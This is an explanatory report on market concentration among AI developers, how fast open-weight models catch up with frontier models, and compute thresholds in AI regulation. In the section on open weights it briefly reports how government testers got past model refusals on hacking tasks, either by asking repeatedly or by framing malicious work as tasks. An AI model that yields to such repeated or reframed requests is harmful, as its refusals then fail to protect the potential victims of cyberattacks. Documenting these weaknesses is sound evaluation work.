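Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer with more customers spends less on training per customer. Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion to train equally good models. Each customer pays $100 a year and uses $60 worth of computing, which leaves $40 towards the cost of training. If one firm has ten times as many customers as the other, it recovers that cost in a tenth of the time.

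| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 million | 10 million |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cost of training | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit or loss | $3 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |
| Training cost per customer | $10 | $100 |

The large firm breaks even at a price of $70, while the small one would have to charge $160 for a product that is no better. If the large firm cuts its price to $80, it still makes a profit of $1 billion a year, but the small firm would lose $0.8 billion a year by matching the cut. If the next model costs $3 billion to train, the large firm can pay for it with one year's profit at the original price, while the small firm has to find investors who believe it will eventually win more customers.

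Real AI companies have a smaller advantage of this kind than ordinary software companies do. An extra copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses compute. OpenAI can spread the cost of research and training over more users, but the cost of serving customers rises with use. In 2025, it used about half its compute for each.

The advantage also depends on the small firm having to pay the full $1 billion. If it could match the large firm's model for $100 million, its training cost per customer would also be $10, and it would make a profit of $0.3 billion. So having more customers protects a large developer only to the extent that others can't match its model cheaply.

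Revenue from one model helps pay for the next. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers with fewer sales have much less to reinvest. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

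The developers' revenue still did not cover their costs by the end of 2025, though. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" company projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and some accounting charges, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors covered the gap because they expected sales to keep growing. The fastest-growing companies can raise the most money this way, but they also depend on investors staying optimistic.

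Finding enough computing power to serve customers has become an obstacle in itself. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) compares supply and demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. According to the summary in the June edition of *The Epoch Brief*, the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. In a shortage, a developer that has already reserved data centres can take on new customers, while a newcomer with an equally good model may have nowhere to run it.

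AI companies can now rent data centres from competitors. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had built one of the largest AI data centres in the world, but Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. This suggests that having a lot of compute isn't enough to win customers.

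Ties to AI developers strengthen the cloud companies that own the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Amazon have also invested billions in the developers they supply. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to profit from AI because every developer needs more of what they sell. Google is in an especially strong position because it sells compute to Anthropic and also competes with Anthropic through its own laboratory, DeepMind.

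Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, goes further and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate partners of the cloud companies. That now looks too strong. OpenAI has signed deals with Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and xAI to its suppliers. Having several possible suppliers gives both companies some bargaining power, although less while computing capacity is short.

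The largest technology companies can also offer their AI to people who already use their other products. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products that support the company's AI assistant, including Gmail, Maps and Android. An independent developer might build a better assistant and still struggle to give it access to a customer's email, calendar and phone. That access matters more for agents, which can do things like book a restaurant for the user, than for chatbots that only suggest one.

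### Companies and countries

Concentration among companies is different from concentration among countries. If the only advanced AI developers were eight equally strong companies in California, customers would have plenty of choice, but governments outside the United States would depend on American companies and law. Breaking up one of those companies would give customers more choice, but it would not make a government in Brazil or Kenya any less dependent on the United States.

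AI is more concentrated by location than a list of companies suggests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding chips smuggled past American export controls. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise that share to roughly 8%, still far below the American share.

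China does much better in models than in chips. The OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, so a large disadvantage in hardware has not kept Chinese developers out of the leading group. That disadvantage may still limit how many customers they can serve.

The United States doesn't control the whole chain either. TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, ASML is Dutch, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. Each of these countries could disrupt the supply of AI chips, although none has a leading developer. Countries with neither chips nor developers are in the weakest position. The OECD expects they can still gain from using AI, but warns that relying on imports exposes them to higher prices, interrupted service and other countries' export controls.

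### Evidence against lasting dominance

The lead in AI changes hands often. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. A model typically stays at the frontier for only a few months by the OECD's measure.

Language model prices have also fallen, by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026 on the OECD's quality-adjusted index. A monopolist would have had little reason to pass on so much of the saving from better chips and software to customers. But the OECD cautions that the cost of using AI may be rising, because AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. Some of the low prices may also be temporary, since investors have been covering developers' losses.

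*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against judging competition by the number of firms. It draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that companies innovate to reshape markets. On this view, large firms grew out of earlier innovations, and the next innovation can displace them. Some evidence from AI supports this. Anthropic used far less compute than OpenAI in 2025 but took the lead on Epoch AI's index a year later, while Meta was still trying to catch up in May 2026 despite owning about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

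There is stronger evidence against any single developer staying dominant than against the leading developers staying dominant as a group. Most of the recent leaders come from a handful of companies that were already rich or had rich backers. Anthropic's rise also earned money for Amazon and Google, which rent it most of its chips. A change of leader among developers therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the companies that supply them, and the hyperscalers' share of compute rose while the lead in models passed between developers.

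Open-weight models add to the competitive pressure on the whole group, because they are only months behind and anyone with enough chips can offer them to customers. The OECD says they lower the costs of entry and hold down prices, but that open-source software can also tie users to the products of whichever company sets the common standards.

### What a financial bust would do

All of this evidence comes from a boom. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those that hit the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

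If investors lost confidence, developers that spend more than they earn would struggle to pay for their next models, or even for the data centres they had already reserved. Their most likely buyers would be companies with profits from other businesses, several of which already supply or partly own them. In the worked example, the small firm survives only while someone covers its losses, and after a bust its larger competitor might be the only company willing to do so.

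Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects different winners, and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy AI assets cheaply after a crash. Nandlall compares this to the late 1990s, when telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell, and many of them went bankrupt. Investors lost huge sums, but the cable was still useful to whoever bought it cheaply.

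Both could be right about different assets. A building with a large electricity connection keeps its value for decades, and a utility could buy it. Chips lose their value much faster. Kshirsagar estimates that they are useful for one to three years, and concludes that a bankrupt data centre full of old chips would not help anyone compete with companies running new ones. Epoch AI's figures suggest a somewhat longer life. For leading chips, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and older chips can still run models for customers. A newcomer could therefore buy some cheap computing after a crash, but probably not enough to train frontier models for long.

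A bust would hurt the largest companies too, since they have committed most of their operating profits to AI. But they could cut back and rely on income from their other businesses, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't do. Wheeler's warning therefore seems well founded for developers that depend on outside money, if competition authorities allow the takeovers.

Railroads are the usual precedent for both the boom and the consolidation in AI. American railroad companies built far ahead of demand, and a financial panic in 1873 ruined many of them. Mergers followed, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. This was the Gilded Age, when a few industrialists grew very rich and many politicians took their bribes. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman fears that AI could bring back the era's political corruption as well as its economics.

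Spending on AI is comparable in scale to spending on the railroads. Zuckerman cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Railroad building averaged 2.24% between 1870 and 1890. However, the railroad figure measures money that companies actually spent, while most of the AI figure is a forecast that would turn out too high if there were a bust.

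Railroads and AI also both have high fixed costs, which favour large firms. But a farmer in the 1880s often had only one railroad within reach, while a business can usually switch AI models in an afternoon. This ease of switching is a large part of why AI prices have fallen without a regulator setting them. The difference would shrink if agents came to hold so much of their users' data that switching became difficult.

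Kshirsagar stresses how AI could turn out worse than the railroads. The railroads charged by weight and distance, knew little about which farms were most profitable, and could not easily go into farming themselves, so farmers kept much of the benefit of cheaper transport. A cloud company can see which of its customers' AI products are growing quickly and release a competing product, as Microsoft and Google are well placed to do in office software. Congress began to regulate railroad rates in 1887, although the rules had little effect for nearly two decades, and no comparable regulator limits what AI companies charge.

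Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could outlast a crash and be used by others, as track and cable were after earlier crashes. The most hopeful difference is that more people could use the models. A bankrupt railroad's track went to whoever could afford to buy it, usually a larger railroad. If an AI developer went bankrupt after publishing its weights, everyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model, including companies that could never have paid to train it.

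## How does a capability spread beyond the companies that first build it?

A capability spreads fastest when a developer publishes the model's weights. Other developers can usually catch up without the weights, because training a model to any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a model to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to explain how AI abilities spread. As chips and algorithms improve, a dollar buys more arithmetic and the same result takes less of it. Together these determine what they call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute.

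Rising compute efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets developers build a better model on the same budget each year (the performance effect), which allows the richest developers to reach abilities that nobody had before.

Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate how a capability spreads with the example of a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, whose budgets stay constant. At first, none of them can train a model with capability X. After one round of efficiency gains the large company can, after another the mid-sized firm can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large company has moved well beyond X, so it still has the best model.

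Later developers catch up completely only where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them now brings almost no benefit. But in direct contests such as financial trading, the leader can keep winning most of the money even if its technical lead shrinks to a tiny one.

### How long should a follower take?

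The paper gives no formula for the follower's delay, but one follows from its model if budgets are also allowed to grow. Suppose the leader has *k* times the follower's training budget, counted in compute. Each year, better algorithms multiply what a unit of compute can achieve by *g*, and both developers multiply their budgets by *h*. The follower's effective compute, meaning its compute adjusted for better algorithms, then grows by a factor of *g* × *h* a year. To match a model the leader has just trained, the follower needs *k* times its present effective compute. If that takes *L* years, then

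(*g* × *h*)^*L* = *k*

and therefore

*L* = ln *k* / ln(*g* × *h*)

With *k* = 10, *g* = 6 and *h* = 2.5, the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

The values of *k* and *h* are only illustrative. The value of *g* comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on a single scale. The paper compares models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same but the amount of compute varied, to estimate how much extra compute alone raises a model's score. It attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms and data. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year.

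That figure is very uncertain because estimates from the three Llama families differ considerably. Plausible values of *g* range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Across that range, the formula gives a lag of between six months and two and a half years.

The formula is more useful for showing what the lag depends on. A leader with ten times the follower's budget is 10 months ahead, and a leader with a hundred times the budget is 20 months ahead. Each further ten months of lead requires ten times as much compute. A leader can also extend its lead by increasing its budget faster than the follower. If the leader's budget grew fourfold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, the budget ratio *k* would rise from 10 to 41 in three years and the lag would lengthen to about 16 months.

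The formula assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains at the same time, which is not quite true. Leading companies hire many of the best researchers, and some design their own chips. They have also become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. If the follower's algorithms improved only threefold a year, it would lag by nearly 14 months, and the lag would grow as the leader's methods pulled further ahead.

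In practice, followers have caught up faster than the formula suggests. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which used about an eleventh of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to estimates by Epoch AI, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Under the formula, Kimi K2.5 should have matched GPT-5 after about 11 months, but it came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index in less than six.

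Algorithms would have to improve 400-fold a year for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget to be only four months behind. Nobody estimates a rate close to that, so followers probably have help that the formula doesn't account for.

### Open weights, copied answers, know-how and theft

An open-weight release is the most obvious way for a capability to spread, because anyone who can afford to run the model gets it immediately. A developer that instead keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can monitor requests, ban abusive customers, improve its filters and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, stresses that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

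Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when someone downloads the weights. But anyone who has the weights can modify the model until it stops refusing, and often they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused to do AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got around this by asking a few more times.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

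A developer has to do its safety work before it publishes a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards.

Open release also has advantages. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and the supplier can't change or discontinue the model. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

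Distillation lets a follower learn from a model whose weights are secret. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Those answers reflect expensive research that the follower did not pay for. The leader can forbid distillation in its terms of service and look for suspicious accounts, but it can't sell answers without letting customers see them.

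It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes to any particular model, since followers have little reason to disclose it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because such a model benefits from compute spent on another model. The lag formula counts only the follower's own compute, so it can't account for distillation.

Know-how spreads too, even though leading companies publish less of it than they used to. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now reach other developers mainly when employees change jobs, details leak, or someone else has the same idea. Rivals also learn that an approach works when a leading company releases a product that uses it.

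*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, models that reason before they answer, and the present era of agents. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. But three eras contain only two such halvings, so the pattern is weak evidence about the next era.

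The last channel is theft. Competitors and foreign governments have obvious reasons to steal a leading model's weights, and Pilz and colleagues add major terrorist groups to the list. A thief gets the newest model without having to train it, and gets all of its abilities, unlike someone who distils it. Thieves also have good reason to keep quiet, so comparisons of published models wouldn't reveal a theft. A capable intelligence agency's true lag could therefore be far shorter than the figures for everyone else.

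### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's study is one of the most careful measurements of the capability lag, though it covers only cyber abilities. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks were suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, while the eight hardest required more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

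AISI also had the models attack simulated networks, which required carrying out a long plan without human help. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another Claude model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new.

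AISI concludes from these tests that the best open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The network results are weaker evidence because there were fewer of them and the simulated networks had no defenders. It is also too early to call the narrowing a trend. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen, and the open models it tested in July had not matched them.

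In the same month, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a broader set of subjects, including mathematics, science and software. Overall, the model performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber ability it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models that GLM-5.2 had matched on AISI's narrow tasks, so the two government bodies found the same four-month gap using different tests.

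Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method. He took each major open-weight model's general score and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

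| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks (GLM-5.2) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
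| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of the best open model | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

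The figures differ partly because open-weight models are better at some things than others. Mozilla finds that they match or beat closed models at building websites but trail in professional knowledge work. They do much worse at finding several facts in a very long document. In one such test, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. An average over many abilities can hide a large gap in the one a particular user or attacker needs.

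The measured gap also depends on the test. On a well-known public test of software engineering, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. One likely reason is that developers tune their models for public tests, or that the answers end up in the training data. The unpublished test might also be harder, which would leave more room for a difference to show. Either way, the shortest lags in the table probably make open models look closer than they are in real work.

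Timing also explains some of the difference between estimates of the lag. Each open-weight release shortens the lag immediately, and the lag then grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month, although the model itself got no worse. An estimate made on the day of a big release will therefore be much lower than an average over the year.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for its capability tests so that blocked requests would not lower their scores. This makes the comparison of ability fair, but the scores overstate how much a closed model would help an ordinary customer with hacking.

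All these measurements count from the date a company releases a closed model, but Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. The published lag is four months, but the company had the capability for seven months before anyone could download a model that had it.

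The longer of the two figures is more relevant to concerns about what a company might do with an ability that nobody else has. The shorter one is more relevant to computer security, because AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Holding a model back can also slow down followers, since they can't distil a model they can't use, and this is part of the case for restricting release.

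### Will small developers catch up in the end?

The companies that trail by a few months are also large. How well much smaller developers can keep up depends on how much the leaders gain from their extra compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this gain will eventually become so small that developers with tiny budgets will have models almost as good as the leaders'.

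Their argument uses a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Lower is better. For a model trained with *C* arithmetic operations, they take the loss to be

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

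They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both developers, better chips multiply compute per dollar by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by 2.8 each year. With these numbers, the formula gives the following results.

| Years since budgets were equal | Leader's budget as a multiple of the small developer's | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
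|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader continues to outspend the small developer by a growing factor. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the period of wide gaps a "governance window", when governments can focus on a few large developers and learn about powerful models before everyone has them. They also warn that those developers could use the same period to accumulate power.

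The gap in loss can shrink even while the lag in time grows. After ten years, the small developer in this example has only reached the level the leader had after about five, and the delay is still growing. The gap in loss shrinks because those years of delay make less and less difference to the loss. So the argument depends on whether small differences in loss matter.

The paper gives some reasons to think they don't. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge rise steeply as loss falls and then level off, so developers on different budgets end up with similar scores. The paper is less certain about models that learn by trial and error or from computer-generated data, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. It also accepts that a slight advantage could be decisive in a contest. Its evidence on training is inconclusive. With the number of weights as a rough stand-in for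 compute, the gap between small and large models looked constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, qualifies the conclusion considerably. It proves that small developers always converge with the leaders on any measure that has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On measures without a limit, the gap usually persists or grows.

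The same improvement can look small when measured by accuracy per step and large when measured by the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right, less than one percentage point more, has the same chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, which is ten times as long.

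The right measure depends on what people want the model for. A smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a stronger chess program. But someone who wants an agent to run a project for a month will keep paying for models that can do longer tasks. Likewise, some dangerous uses need only a model that is good enough, while others depend on outdoing a defender, who may have the better model.

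Developers on small budgets appear to be falling behind. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, which has no upper limit, frontier models have been improving by about 0.55 points a year. Better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed fixed, so a developer that never increased its compute would fall further behind each year.

Small developers may also get less than their share of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought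 the total to less than a hundredfold.

Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at large scale. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

The change of design alone gives a projected 352-fold gain in efficiency at 2023 compute levels. A better rule for how much text to use with a model of a given size multiplies that by 3.7, and it also helps large models most. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the projected 3,360-fold gain over the period. For very small models, the researchers estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than chips improved.

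This contradicts the assumption that a better algorithm helps everyone equally, which underlies both the simple lag formula and *Meek Models*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, judged that scale had a negligible effect on the gains from better algorithms. But it relied on past results, in which the newest algorithms usually went with the biggest budgets, so the effects of algorithm and scale are hard to separate without experiments.

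The experiments were also limited by their small scale. The largest model had 29 million weights, while some current models have a trillion, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the model sizes tested. The study leaves out progress since 2023, such as the training methods behind reasoning models, and includes no experiments on better training data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large developers but suggests this may be because the industry was scaling up, so researchers looked for methods that worked at large scale. If that is right, researchers with little compute might find methods that suit small models, though they have had less money to look for them.

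Fogelson and colleagues argue that scale-dependent progress does not change their long-run result, because it has the same effect as a leader increasing its spending faster. Small developers would still converge with the leaders on measures that have an upper limit, but later. The same holds if leaders keep some of their methods secret, as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. In practice the delay could last decades, so the result is of little use to small developers or to governments planning for the next few years.

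Scale-dependent progress is a much smaller obstacle for the companies now closest behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 each took more than 10^24 operations to train. That is over 300 times the compute level that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for 2023, so these companies are well within the range where the big gains appear. Individuals, universities and small firms are the developers who miss out on these gains.

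Those groups can still use what the larger followers publish. Someone with $1,000 will probably never train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use an estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year. In their calculations, the gap closes much sooner for people who run models than for people who train them.

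## Can governments oversee AI by tracking chips and training runs?

Nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them, so most plans for overseeing AI start earlier, with the chips that train the model. This approach, called compute governance, appeals to governments because chips are physical objects that customs officers can seize and inspectors can count. Its main weakness is that training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

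### Why chips looked like fissile material

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for starting with compute. Large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply them, which is much harder with an idea or a file. Compute is quantifiable, since a developer can count the operations in a training run. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, so a government needs only their cooperation.

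An appendix to the paper compares compute with uranium. An inspector who knew where all the large data centres were would know where anyone could train a frontier model, much as nuclear inspectors know where a country could make fissile material.

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways governments could use chips and training runs to oversee AI. Cloud companies and developers could report large training runs, and an international registry could record who owns each advanced chip. More intrusive options include limiting how many chips an owner can link together and requiring several parties to approve a risky run before the chips can carry it out. The contributors disagreed about which options were desirable. They also warned that better algorithms, smuggling, and dangerous models that need little compute could all undermine such controls.

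### The rules that governments adopted

Export controls are the oldest of these tools. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and Washington tightened the limits a year later. The policy has since become partly about trade. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. New rules the next month allowed such sales case by case.

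Export controls can keep chips away from a country, but a government can't learn from them what anyone does with the chips it allows. Reporting requirements are meant to provide that information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order relied on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines from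 August 2026.

California put its threshold at 10^26 in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review, anyone who has trained or started to train a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

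CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's SB 53 places duties only on developers, while an earlier bill that failed would also have covered the companies that supply the compute. Under SB 53, the developer therefore counts its own computing operations, and no supplier has to report a figure that the state could compare with the developer's. This makes the law less like nuclear inspection than its use of compute suggests.

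### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year. Training that once took *C* operations then takes *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years. With the estimate of a sixfold gain per year, the time it takes for 10^26 to become 10^25 is

*t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months. After another 15 months, the same result takes 10^24 operations. If the gain is only threefold a year, which is well within the uncertainty, each tenfold drop takes about 25 months.

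In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. Some frontier models therefore fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which was meant to identify them.

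SB 53 may still cover Anthropic as a company, because a single training run above the compute threshold is enough to make it a frontier developer. But the law requires developers to publish a report on release only for frontier models, and a model trained below the threshold doesn't count as one, however capable it is.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had already left out an incident involving Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

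If efficiency did improve sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about 15 months of progress. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, 15 months before Anthropic's disclosure, so a threshold of 10^25 in December 2026 would cover models with roughly the same abilities as 10^26 did when the law passed. As efficiency kept improving, models with those abilities would immediately start to fall below the new threshold.

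The disclosure also showed that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. McCandlish acknowledged that AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. A company can easily calculate its training compute from its own logs, but outsiders have to guess from prices, chip purchases and the model's speed.

AI may also speed up the erosion of compute-based oversight by helping to find better algorithms. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of this research, even if training runs don't grow much. Kembery describes a related possibility, the "slipstream effect", in which the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls faster as frontier models get larger and help with research.

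A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that cheaper computing and growing investment could bring more and more developers above the threshold, which would be a problem if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced companies. The threshold would have to rise to keep up with the largest training runs, but fall to keep covering models with the same dangerous ability.

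California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls sixfold a year, even a threshold updated annually would be six times too high for that ability just before each update.

### Why training size says less about ability

The size of a training run was most informative when developers spent nearly all of a model's compute on pre-training. They now spend a larger share of it on reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers.

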